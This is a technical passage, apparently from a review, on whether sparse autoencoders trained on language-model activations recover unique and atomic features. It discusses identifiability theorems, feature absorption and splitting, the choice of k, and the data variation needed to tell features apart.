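The theorems so far allow any method of finding the codes, however slow, but an SAE has to compute them with a single matrix multiplication followed by a sparsifier. Song and colleagues argue that TopK training nonetheless leads to a dictionary that satisfies the spark condition. Their argument uses a "round-trip" property, which means that decoding any *k*-sparse code and encoding the result gives the same code back. Two different *k*-sparse codes then can't decode to the same vector, because the encoder would have to return both. They show that an SAE has this property if it reconstructs its training data perfectly and if every *k*-sparse code occurs as the encoding of some training example. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the second condition on a finite dataset.

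A more basic problem with this argument is that an SAE with more atoms than dimensions and *k* of at least 2 never has the round-trip property. To return the exact coefficient of *a*ᵢ in every mixture of two atoms, row *i* of the encoder matrix must have a dot product of 1 with *a*ᵢ and 0 with every atom that *a*ᵢ can be mixed with. If every row satisfies this, the atoms are linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than dimensions. A TopK SAE can approximate the round-trip property, and the score of 0.97 suggests that this can be good enough to learn the atoms, but the proof doesn't apply to it.

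The problem disappears if only one feature is active at a time. The encoder can then use the atoms themselves as its rows, and the active atom always gets the highest score. This helps to explain the conditions in Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*. They study activations from a small network that compresses many features into fewer dimensions, and an SAE without offsets whose encoder and decoder share their weights. They prove that the SAE with the lowest reconstruction loss recovers the true features under three conditions:

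- The true features are extremely sparse. Each is zero with probability *S*, independently of the others, and *S* approaches 1.
- The SAE has a sparse activation function, such as ReLU or TopK.
- The SAE has at least as many hidden units as there are true features. (They prove that the solution is unique only when the two numbers are equal.)

In the limit, almost every input that contains any feature contains exactly one, so this is effectively *k* = 1. Real activations are probably far from this limit. With 1,000 features and an average of one active per input, only about 58% of inputs with any active features have exactly one. With an average of 40 active, almost none do. For ReLU, the recovery argument also requires that no two atoms have a positive cosine, and a space can hold at most twice as many such atoms as it has dimensions.

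Cui and colleagues use four counterexamples to argue that their conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. The counterexample for extreme sparsity has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and an input in which the first two are active. A ReLU SAE with these directions as its atoms recovers both correctly. Recovery fails only if the SAE keeps a single feature. An input with the two opposite features active would be a better counterexample, since they cancel and leave a zero vector. Even then, one failure shows only that recovery isn't guaranteed without the condition. Hillar and Sommer's theorems show that data with several active features per input can still determine a dictionary. A one-layer encoder may not be able to compute that dictionary's codes exactly, however.

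### When the number of features is unknown

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so it matters whether dictionaries of different sizes can explain the same activations. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove an identifiability theorem that covers this case. They assume that each activation vector is a non-negative combination of features and that four conditions hold as the number of features *n* grows:

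- The number of features active on any input stays below a fixed limit.
- Each feature is reasonably strong, on average, on the inputs where it is active.
- The cosine between any two features approaches zero.
- For any two features, the share of one feature's inputs on which the other is also active is much smaller than 1/√*n*.

The theorem states that a smallest set of features then exists. Any other set that reproduces the data and satisfies the same conditions is either nearly the same set, up to order and scale, or a finer version of it. In a finer version, an original feature is split into several, and a non-negative combination of them points in nearly the original direction.

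The co-occurrence condition is the least realistic. With 16,384 features, 1/√*n* is less than 0.8%. A feature for a dog breed that is active only when a "dog" feature is also active has a co-occurrence of 100%. Even unrelated features can exceed the limit, because a feature active on 5% of all inputs is typically active on about 5% of the inputs of any unrelated feature. The limit also seems to matter in practice, at least for the training algorithm Chen and colleagues propose. In synthetic data with 256 features, where 1/√*n* is 6.25%, the share of features the algorithm recovered dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached this value.

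They also prove that a simplified version of this algorithm finds all the features, whereas most identifiability results assume that training has already succeeded. The proof requires random Gaussian features and a very wide SAE. With three equally strong features per input, the required number of hidden units grows at least as fast as the number of features to the power 2.5, which is about a million for 256 features. In their synthetic experiment, 2,048 hidden units were enough when co-occurrence was low, so the width requirement seems much stricter than necessary.

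*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compares a true dictionary with rivals that reproduce every activation exactly. The true dictionary has *M* atoms and non-negative codes that use at most *K* atoms per input. The paper assumes that this dictionary satisfies the lower half of the restricted isometry property for sets of up to 2*K* atoms, that rivals satisfy the corresponding condition, and that the data contain every combination of *K* atoms in widely varying proportions. Theorem 1 states that a rival with fewer than *M* atoms must use at least 2*K* atoms on some input. Every rival, whatever its size, uses at least *K* atoms on some input, and a rival with exactly *M* atoms that never uses more than *K* on an input is the true dictionary in a different order.

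The three atoms in a plane show that a rival can reach this limit. If every activation vector is a positive multiple of *a*₁, *a*₂ or *a*₃, then *M* = 3 and *K* = 1. The smaller dictionary of *a*₁ and *a*₂ also reproduces every vector exactly, but it needs two atoms for each multiple of *a*₃. Peng and colleagues' general proof links each true atom to the rival atoms that reconstruct it. If the rival always uses fewer than 2*K* atoms per vector, every group of true atoms is linked to at least as many rival atoms. Each true atom can then be matched to a different rival atom, so the rival can't be smaller.

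Theorem 1 doesn't rule out larger dictionaries whose codes are at least as long, such as the true dictionary plus an atom that is never active. It also implies that an SAE with too few atoms can't be exact unless its codes are at least twice as long as the true ones. Real SAEs always leave some error, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply to them directly.

### Approximate restricted isometry

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* concerns statistical identifiability, so it needs no assumptions about a true dictionary. Nelson and colleagues also weaken the restricted isometry property. In their approximate version, the inequalities only have to hold for sets of atoms that come from pairs of actual inputs, where each set contains every atom active on at least one of the two inputs. If two atoms never appear together in such a set, it doesn't matter how similar they are.

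To measure how far a dictionary is from satisfying this condition, take a set *S* of atoms and let *G* be the table of their dot products with one another. The measure is

tr(*G*²)/|*S*| − 1

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and |*S*| is the number of atoms. For two atoms with cosine *c*, *G* has rows (1, *c*) and (*c*, 1). Both diagonal entries of *G*² are 1 + *c*², so the measure is (2 + 2*c*²)/2 − 1 = *c*². It is 0 for perpendicular atoms, 0.49 for a cosine of 0.7 and 1 for identical atoms. For a larger set, it equals the average squared cosine between atoms multiplied by |*S*| − 1. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, this gives 79/768, or about 0.10.

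Nelson and colleagues estimated the measure from the 2*k* atoms with the highest encoder scores on each input. With *k* = 40, the value was 0.098 for a TopK SAE on synthetic data with random true atoms, and 0.183 for a TopK SAE on activations from Pythia-160M. The top-scoring atoms on real inputs therefore overlap more than random directions do. But the measure is an average, so it can miss a serious problem in a single pair. If 2 atoms out of 80 were identical and all the others perpendicular, it would be only 2/80 = 0.025, yet nothing would determine how to divide a coefficient between the identical two. So a low value is some evidence of unique codes, but it doesn't show that the isometry condition holds.

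Their Theorem 3.6 applies to two SAEs that both satisfy the approximate condition at level δ and have a squared reconstruction error of at most ε on almost every input. It also assumes varied data, including, for any two atoms, inputs that activate each one without the other. The SAEs are then nearly identifiable in the sense defined earlier. If δ, *k* and the data are fixed, the tolerances for both atoms and codes approach zero as ε does.

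Current SAEs are not close to this limit. On Pythia-160M activations, scaled to length 1, the TopK SAE had an average squared error of 0.166, so a typical error vector is about 0.4 times as long as the input. Even if two codes used the same dictionary and δ were only 0.5, errors of that size would allow the codes to differ by up to 2 × 0.41/√0.5, or about 1.15. That is longer than the input, so the isometry bound does not usefully restrict how much the codes can differ.

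### Sparse features and sparse codes

Real activations and real training can violate the assumptions of all these results. The table lists what each result requires.

| Result | Sparsity | Reconstruction error | Dictionary size and *k* | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer | Every input is a sum of at most *k* true atoms | None | Both known | Has found an exact solution |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | As above, plus bounded noise | Below a threshold | *k* known, size known or slightly too large | Has found a solution within the noise |
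| Cui and colleagues | Almost never more than one active feature | Approaches zero in the limit | At least as many SAE features as true ones | Has reached the global optimum |
| Chen and colleagues, identifiability theorem | A fixed limit on active features, with little co-occurrence | None | Neither known | Has found an exact solution |
| Peng and colleagues, Theorem 1 | At most *K* true atoms per input | None | Compares different sizes and values of *k* | Has found an exact solution |
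| Nelson and colleagues, Theorem 3.6 | Both SAEs use at most *k* atoms; no true features assumed | Small on almost every input | Both SAEs use the same values | Has reached low error in both runs |

Most of these results require the network's true features to be sparse, and the sparse codes of a trained SAE are not evidence that they are. A TopK SAE produces codes with at most *k* active features for any data, even a round Gaussian cloud, which has no separate features to find.

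The reconstruction error also doesn't show whether the true features are sparse, because the SAE's own limitations can cause a large error even when the data are exactly sparse. Nelson and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on synthetic data in which every vector was an exact sum of 40 out of 4,096 atoms. Its error was 0.447, much higher than the 0.166 on Pythia-160M, partly because the synthetic coefficients could be negative and those of the SAE could not.

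Even if the true features are sparse, researchers must choose *k* without knowing how many are active. Song and colleagues tested different values of *k* on synthetic data with 40 atoms in 8 dimensions, 8 of them active on each input. Recovery was best at *k* = 8, fell sharply for smaller values and declined gradually for larger ones. They suggest that too small a *k* forces the SAE to merge or ignore features, and recommend choosing a slightly high value when unsure. The advice may be sound, but this experiment provides little evidence about uniqueness. In 8 dimensions, any 8 linearly independent atoms can reproduce every vector exactly. Almost any dictionary could therefore fit the data perfectly at *k* = 8, so the peak must come from how the SAE trains rather than from a unique solution.

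Training can also stop short of the best solution. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 vectors in 80 dimensions, each a non-negative combination of 5 out of 100 random atoms, with some atoms much more common than others. Such a dictionary almost certainly satisfies the spark condition, although the data include only a small fraction of the 75 million possible sets of 5 atoms. A standard SAE with the correct *k* and dictionary size reached an average cosine similarity of only 0.48 with the true atoms. A modified SAE that learns its features in a fixed order reached 0.81 on the same data, with less than a third of the reconstruction error. The standard SAE's training had therefore stopped at a worse solution than the data allowed, even by its own objective.

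## Atomic features: when a sparse code merges or splits concepts

Even if a sparse solution is unique and training finds it, its atoms can be the wrong units. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, and every input shows one coloured shape, with both concepts always at strength 1. Six atoms, one per colour and one per shape, reproduce every activation vector with *k* = 2. Nine atoms, one per combination, do so with *k* = 1. For an SAE with nine atoms and *k* = 1, the combinations are the only exact solution, because the data contain nine directions and each needs its own atom. But an atomic feature is one that isn't a blend of simpler features the network also represents, and a combination such as "blue square" is a blend of blue and square.

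*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this example. The example is consistent with Peng and colleagues' Theorem 1, because the theorem requires atoms to occur together in widely varying proportions. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" varied independently, a single "blue square" atom could not reproduce all the blue squares. How often real concepts vary this freely is an empirical question.

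### Splitting, absorption and merging

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower features in a larger SAE replace one broad feature in a smaller SAE. It is often harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE with one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Both are easy to recognise, and a researcher who wants the broader concept can combine them.

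Feature absorption is harder to notice. A feature seems to represent a general concept but stays inactive on some inputs where the concept is present. A narrower feature activates on those inputs instead, and its atom contains the general concept's direction.

Merging occurs when one atom blends concepts that often appear together, even if neither is a special case of the other. Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* that if two features often occur together in roughly fixed proportions, an atom for the combination makes the code sparser. An SAE with few atoms may then have one for this combination and none for some rarer feature. Peng and colleagues found a likely case in an SAE with 4,096 features, where a single feature responded to the word "transform", to electrical transformers and to the Transformers film franchise.

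Absorption is possible because we can rewrite the sum of a parent concept and its child in more than one way. Let *b* and *p* be perpendicular atoms of length one for "bird" and "penguin", and suppose an input has bird at strength 3 and penguin at strength 1. Then

3*b* + 1*p* = 0*b* + 1(*p* + 3*b*)

The right-hand side uses one feature instead of two. The fused atom *p* + 3*b* has length √10, so rescaling it to length one makes its coefficient about 3.16. The L1 penalty falls from 4 to about 3.16, and the reconstruction stays the same. A researcher inspecting this SAE would find a "bird" feature that is inactive on penguins.

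Absorption is limited because real feature strengths vary. With the same fused atom, an input with bird at 4 and penguin at 1 still needs the bird feature at strength 1. The code again has two active features, but its coefficients sum to 4.16 instead of 5. An input with bird at 2 and penguin at 1 would need a bird coefficient of −1, but the SAE's coefficients can't be negative. Full absorption is exact only if the two strengths keep a fixed ratio. Partial absorption, with less of *b* in the fused atom, lowers the L1 penalty without any error as long as the parent's strength never falls below some fixed multiple of the child's.

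Chanin and colleagues prove this for the case where both concepts have strength 1. They let the child's atom contain a share δ of the parent's direction, from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the expected L1 penalty from the two features is

*p*₁₁(2 − δ) + *p*₁₀

where *p*₁₁ is the share of inputs with both concepts and *p*₁₀ the share with only the parent. The penalty is lowest at full absorption. The proof lets the child's atom grow longer than one. If we fix its length, the coefficients on an input with both concepts fall from a total of 2 to √2 instead of 1, so the conclusion still holds.

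In their experiments, an SAE with four atoms recovered four perpendicular features perfectly when the features were independent. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the SAE learned the absorbed solution. When the parent's strength varied somewhat, absorption became partial. The parent's coefficient was 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were at full strength, and zero when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. A weaker form of absorption appeared even when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time.

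They found the same pattern in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. One feature seemed to detect tokens that start with "S", but it was inactive on the token "short", while a feature for the word "short" was active. The "short" feature's atom had only about a fifth of the first feature's alignment with the "starts with S" direction, which they had found with a linear classifier. But its coefficient was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Setting the "short" feature to zero affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from the atom before zeroing the feature, so the absorbed direction mattered to the model's answer.

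Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. All of this evidence comes from a spelling task, where the correct labels are known. The measure counts only clear cases, in which the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature dominates, so it probably underestimates how often absorption occurs in this task.

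### Which features an optimal dictionary can contain

These proofs start from known features and show that an SAE's training objective can favor blending them. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) makes no assumption about how the data arose. It analyzes the L1 objective, with ideal codes in place of a one-layer encoder, to determine which features can appear together at an optimum, where no small change to the codes lowers the loss.

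For two features that are each sometimes inactive, the condition uses the second feature's coefficient minus its average, divided by that average. This value is −1 when the second feature is inactive and higher when it is active. If θ is the angle between the two atoms, −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest of these values across all inputs where the first feature is inactive.

Let the first feature be "bird" and the second "penguin". Penguin is never active when bird is inactive, so the only value we collect is −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two atoms must be identical. A concept and its special case therefore can't both have their own features in an optimal dictionary, whatever the angle between them.

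Splitting and absorption both remove the conflict. Splitting replaces "bird" with separate features for penguins, sparrows and so on. Absorption keeps a "bird" feature but restricts it to birds other than penguins. In both cases, each feature is sometimes active without the others, which makes the condition much easier to satisfy.

With unlimited atoms, splitting continues until every direction in which the data lie, measured from the SAE's offset, can have its own atom. Suppose two atoms with coefficients *s* and *t* reconstruct some vector. A single atom pointing along that vector needs a coefficient of at most *s* + *t*, because a straight line to a point is never longer than a bent path. Replacing two shared atoms with one dedicated atom therefore never raises the L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues' extreme case, an SAE with unlimited atoms and *k* = 1, has the same uninformative solution.

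Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on an L1 SAE for GPT-2 Small. None of 14 million feature pairs violated it on the SAE's training data, but some did on French and German text and on computer code. For example, a feature for French loan words, rare in English, was active across much of French Wikipedia, including everywhere a certain grammatical feature was active. The SAE's objective rules out nested features on the training data, so their absence there is not evidence that GPT-2 lacks nested concepts.

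The condition is necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal. It applies to the L1 objective, but not directly to TopK SAEs.

### When *k* is too low or too high

The training objective of a TopK SAE doesn't reward using fewer than *k* features on an input. But if an input contains more than *k* concepts, the SAE with one atom per concept has to leave some out, and blended atoms can reduce the error. Suppose 40% of inputs contain only "bird", 40% contain "bird" and "penguin" at equal strength 1, and the rest contain neither. With *k* = 1 and the correct atoms, the SAE misses one of the two concepts on every penguin input, so the average squared error is 0.4. Replacing the "penguin" atom with an equal blend of the two directions reduces the error to zero.

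*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) uses an example with these frequencies in a proof about two perpendicular features and an SAE with *k* = 1. The proof shows that the best atoms are blends whenever the two features sometimes occur together. A second theorem states that, if *k* is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the loss, so training that starts from the correct atoms will move away from them.

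Their experiments used data generated from five perpendicular features, with an average of two active per input and the first feature positively correlated with the other four. They started an SAE at the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active features on average. (They used BatchTopK, which sets the average number of active features across a batch instead of the exact number per input, so *k* can be a fraction.) After training, the atoms for the other four features each contained some of the first feature's direction. When the correlation was negative, they contained a negative amount of it, and when there was no correlation, they contained none.

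Negative correlations are common in language, because most topics rarely occur together. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example, an atom for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Adding such an atom to a model's activations would change much more than the concept it is labeled with.

In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, an SAE with *k* = 11 recovered all 50. With *k* = 5, every atom was a blend of features, yet the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same sparsity. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which here would have led them to choose the wrong dictionary. With *k* = 18, the SAE mixed some features but learned many correctly.

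Too low a *k* was also harder to correct during training than too high a *k*. The SAE recovered the correct features when *k* fell from 20 to 11, but many atoms remained wrong when *k* rose from 2 to 11. These results support choosing a slightly high *k* more strongly than Song and colleagues' experiment in 8 dimensions does.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average absolute cosine between all pairs of atoms as a guide to the correct *k* for a real language model, since atoms that share blended-in directions become more alike. In their synthetic data, this average was lowest at or near the correct *k*. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once *k* fell below about 200. SAEs with *k* near 200 also did best on a set of more than 100 tasks that test how well a few features can classify text. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100 active features, so they may contain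 many blends.

The figure of 200 is only a rough guide. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the average cosine barely changed over a wide range of *k*. At *k* = 750, some features seemed to be active too often and others not often enough, which suggests that no single value suits every feature. In the same model, Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter features were cleanest with about 25 to 100 active features, depending on the layer. The best *k* may depend on which concepts a researcher is looking for.

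### Stitching SAEs together and decomposing their atoms

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find what they call canonical units, a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at one layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling the number of features each time from 768 to 98,304.

Their test of completeness, called stitching, inserts a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature contains information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the combined SAE includes it twice. Testing every combination of features would take too long, so they classified a feature as novel if its cosine similarity with every atom in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, because adding such features usually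 reduced the error.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE were novel compared with the smallest. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the closest atoms in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3. Adding all the novel features to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of features had a match with cosine similarity above 0.7, so ordinary differences between training runs probably explain few of the novel features.

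The remaining features overlapped with ones the smaller SAE already had. Leask and colleagues swapped these in groups, removing the old versions as they inserted the new ones. By adding novel features and then swapping the others, they moved step by step from one SAE to the next size up, and the error fell on average at each stage. The same procedure worked on two Gemma Scope SAEs, but there the threshold separating novel from overlapping features was a cosine of 0.4. The number of novel features therefore depends on a threshold they had to choose separately for each model.

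These results are strong evidence that small SAEs are incomplete. The error fell from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.14 with 98,304, and the last doubling still reduced it by about 6%. But the results don't show that every SAE must be incomplete, since adding features might stop adding information at some much larger size.

One test of atomicity is to train a "meta-SAE" on another SAE's dictionary, treating each atom as if it were an activation vector. In one experiment, the dictionary had 49,152 atoms, and the meta-SAE reconstructed each one using about four of its own 2,304 atoms. The atom for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposed into atoms for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The atom for the Android operating system decomposed into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

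They checked the decompositions by giving GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's parts and asking it to pick the feature from five options. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the atoms of ordinary SAEs of similar size. When they replaced each part with its nearest atom from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse.

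This is good evidence that atoms in large SAEs share interpretable components, but weaker evidence that they are only sums of those components. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms, and the other 45% could include a direction specific to Einstein. The network might represent Einstein as a separate concept whose direction happens to lie near those for "scientist" and "German". Like any SAE, a meta-SAE also returns a sparse decomposition whether or not its data have separate parts.

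Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives canonical units, and recommend trying several sizes for each task. They note that they studied only two models and no very large SAEs. Their GPT-2 SAEs used only 35 to 44 features per input on average. That sparsity may have caused some of the blends they found, in which case a larger dictionary with less sparse codes might contain fewer of them.

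### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues argue for this more optimistic possibility. According to their recovery principle, a small SAE should find the most common atomic features, and a larger one should keep those and add rarer ones. On this view, a small SAE should be incomplete, but many of its features can still be correct.

Their Theorem 2 makes this precise. Let *pᵢ* be the share of inputs on which true atom *i* is active. Rank the true atoms from most to least common, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these shares for all atoms after the *m*-th. A learned dictionary of size *m* then recovers atom *i* if

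*pᵢ* ≥ *C* × *T*(*m*)

where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on *m* or on the total number of true atoms. To recover an atom means to learn one whose cosine with it is above a chosen level, and whose feature is active on nearly the same inputs. Roughly speaking, a dictionary of size *m* must make some errors on the rarer atoms it has no room for, but failing to represent a much more common atom would add a larger error than a good solution can have.

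The theorem assumes that every activation vector is an exact sum of *K* true atoms, that the learned dictionary uses the same *K*, and that its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. For every pair of true atoms, each must also be active on some inputs where the other is not, and the atoms' strengths must vary over their whole range. If the *i*-th most common atom occurs with frequency proportional to 1/*i*², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of the SAE's size *m*, so doubling that number requires an SAE four times as large. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the theorem guarantees.

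A parent and child violate one of these assumptions, since the child never occurs alone. Theorem 3 covers families of one parent and two children, with exactly one child active whenever the parent is. It guarantees that a large enough dictionary has features that are active on nearly the same inputs as the parent and each child. It doesn't guarantee the right directions, because for any λ ≥ 0

*z*₁*b* + *z*₂*p* = (*z*₁ + λ*z*₂)*b* + *z*₂(*p* − λ*b*)

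where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the strengths of bird and penguin. Both versions have the same features active on the same inputs, so the data can't determine the penguin direction. Absorption corresponds to a negative λ. Theorem 3 excludes it by assuming that a child is sometimes much stronger than its parent, in which case a negative λ would make the bird coefficient negative on some inputs.

Dorrell's result, that a parent and child can't both have features in an optimal dictionary, is compatible with this because the two results concern different objectives. The L1 penalty falls when the parent's coefficient shrinks. The loss in Theorem 3 is only the reconstruction error, and *K* is large enough for parent and child to be active together, so absorption brings no benefit.

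To test these predictions, Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 90 million texts. They used vectors from two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Of the features in the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model had a match in every one of the five larger SAEs, at a cosine of at least 0.7. When they compared activity across texts instead of atoms, and required a correlation of at least 0.7, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. (They also found shared features between SAEs trained on different datasets.)

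The tests on hierarchies used three sets of labelled concepts: the first letters of words, the locations of cities, and biological species. On average, the two largest SAE sizes gave the best recovery at every level of each hierarchy. In the Gemini SAEs, the feature for words starting with "a" disappeared at intermediate sizes and returned at larger ones. For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of words on which the best "a" feature was active.

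| SAE size | *k* | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 features, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of those words, and their atoms contained part of the "a" direction. At 131,072 features, the SAE had a general "a" feature as well as the specific ones.

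The main runs used a higher *k* for larger SAEs, so this comparison varies both *k* and dictionary size. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same *k* as the largest, the "a" feature no longer disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too low a *k*, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The return of the "a" feature in the main runs is therefore weak evidence about the effect of dictionary size. The persistence result is less affected by this problem, because Peng and colleagues obtained similar results with *k* fixed at 128.

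The kind of model and the matching threshold limit what the persistence result shows. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, usually so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors, whereas a residual stream has a vector for each token. Peng and colleagues haven't tested residual streams, where Leask and colleagues found apparent blends and Chanin and colleagues found absorption. The disagreement could come from the type of vector, the value of *k* or the training objective, and no experiment so far has separated their effects.

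A cosine threshold of 0.7 is also too low to tell an atomic feature from a blend. An equal mixture of two perpendicular atoms has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match for either. The "ab" atom at 2,048 features was about 0.85 times the largest SAE's "ab" atom plus 0.36 times its "a" atom. If those two atoms are nearly perpendicular, its cosine with the pure "ab" atom is about 0.85, well above the threshold. Peng and colleagues also used the largest SAE's atoms as stand-ins for true atoms, so their analysis can't show whether those atoms are themselves blends.

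Roughly 70% of features have a recognisable counterpart at every larger dictionary size tested, which is evidence that changing the size does not replace most features with unrelated ones. But a feature that blends two concepts could persist just as well if those concepts nearly always occur together.

### Criteria for a set of units

Whether a feature counts as atomic also depends on how finely we divide concepts. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define atomic units by their role in explanations. A unit is atomic if an explanation assigns credit to it directly, without dividing it further. This is a looser definition than the one above, because a "penguin" feature that the network builds from simpler parts could still be a good unit for explaining an answer about penguins. They derive five criteria for a useful set of features:

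- **Non-redundancy:** no two features represent the same concept.
- **Completeness:** every relevant concept has a feature.
- **Monosemanticity:** no feature mixes unrelated concepts.
- **No dead units:** every feature is sometimes active.
- **Per-input sparsity:** few features are active on any one input, so that a person can follow the explanation.

The first four criteria together amount to a one-to-one correspondence between features and concepts, which is possible only if the dictionary has the right size. With too few features, some concepts have no feature or share one. With too many, some features are dead or redundant. The right size depends on the level of detail at which a researcher lists the concepts. Zhang and Wang describe the criteria as necessary but not sufficient for causal claims, which also depend on how later layers use the features.

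The evaluation covered more than 600 SAEs. To test monosemanticity, a language model read a description of a feature and ranked three inputs by how strongly they activate it. Random guessing would give the correct order one time in six. The model ranked the inputs correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contribute most to the codes, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. This gap is small, and it was absent in two of the seven SAE architectures. The difference in redundancy was larger. In the median SAE, these dominant features had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average feature, counting pairs of atoms with a cosine of at least 0.7.

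Some near-duplicates are examples of what Zhang and Wang call feature sharding, in which several features have similar atoms but are active in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their atoms had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations changed its output in nearly the same way. But both features were active on only 7 of the 366 tokens on which at least one was active.

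## Variation in the data: what must change for two features to be told apart

If two concepts always occur together at strengths in a fixed ratio, they add the same direction to every activation vector. No training objective can then determine how to divide that direction between them. Whether an SAE can learn two features instead of one blend therefore depends on variation across distributions. (This is unrelated to "explained variance", which measures reconstruction quality.)

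Identifiability proofs rely on three forms of variation. Features can occur separately, with some inputs containing French without legal text and others legal text without French. Their strengths can vary independently, so a text can be strongly French but only slightly legal. And some contexts or interventions can change one feature but not others, for example when a website translates its contracts from French into English.

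### One pair of features in three datasets

Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be perpendicular unit vectors for "French" and "legal text". An input with French at strength *s* and legal text at strength *t* adds *sa*₁ + *ta*₂ to the activation vector.

Suppose first that the French feature is always twice as strong as the legal-text feature. Together they then contribute a multiple of 2*a*₁ + *a*₂ on every input, and an SAE can learn this direction with a single atom. But any two vectors with this sum would fit the data as well as 2*a*₁ and *a*₂, so only the sum can be recovered.

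Now suppose that both concepts are still always present, but the ratio of their strengths varies between 1:2 and 2:1. The inputs fill a wedge in the plane of *a*₁ and *a*₂, which is enough to recover the plane but not the two directions. Atoms along the edges of the wedge, 2*a*₁ + *a*₂ and *a*₁ + 2*a*₂, also reproduce every input with non-negative coefficients, so a TopK SAE with *k* = 2 has zero loss with either pair. An L1 penalty is lower for the wrong pair, whose coefficients sum to about 0.75(*s* + *t*) instead of *s* + *t* for an input with strengths *s* and *t*. If the ratios varied more widely, the edges of the wedge would lie closer to *a*₁ and *a*₂, so very uneven mixtures can partly make up for the lack of inputs with only one concept.

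Finally, suppose that 30% of inputs contain only French, 30% contain only legal text, and 40% contain both in varying ratios. The correct atoms use 1.4 features per input on average, and any other pair needs at least 1.7, so each direction is now recoverable. Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing words for a small vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree", but would then need another word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own.

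Each concept has to occur without the other. If legal text never appeared without French, the atom for legal text could contain some of the French direction, just as the "penguin" atom could contain some of "bird". Using fewer features must also lower the SAE's loss. A TopK SAE with *k* = 2 and only these two concepts to encode gains nothing from the correct atoms. They help only when other concepts also need some of the *k* active features.

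How often the concepts occur apart also matters. Suppose that, of the inputs with at least one of the two concepts, 98% contain both at strength 1, 1% contain only the first and 1% contain only the second. A single blended atom then has an average squared error of 0.01 on these inputs. If 50% contained both and 25% contained each alone, the error would be 0.25. In the first case, an SAE with a limited dictionary may do better overall by keeping the blended atom and using the spare atom for something else, even though the data are enough to separate the concepts in principle.

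### Conditions on one unlabelled distribution

The last of these datasets doesn't need labels showing which inputs contain French, because features are sparse and each set of active features acts as a context in which all the others are off. The identifiability results for SAEs therefore require only one sufficiently varied distribution.

Nelson and colleagues state two such requirements for their Theorem 3.6, which concerns agreement between training runs. One is sufficient richness. For any two atoms *i* and *j* and two inputs chosen at random, there must be some chance that *i* is the only atom active on both inputs, and some chance that *i* is active on one input and *j* on the other, with no atom active on both. When two inputs share exactly one active atom, the subspaces spanned by their active atoms can meet along that atom alone. Hillar and Sommer's proof also isolates individual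 atoms this way.

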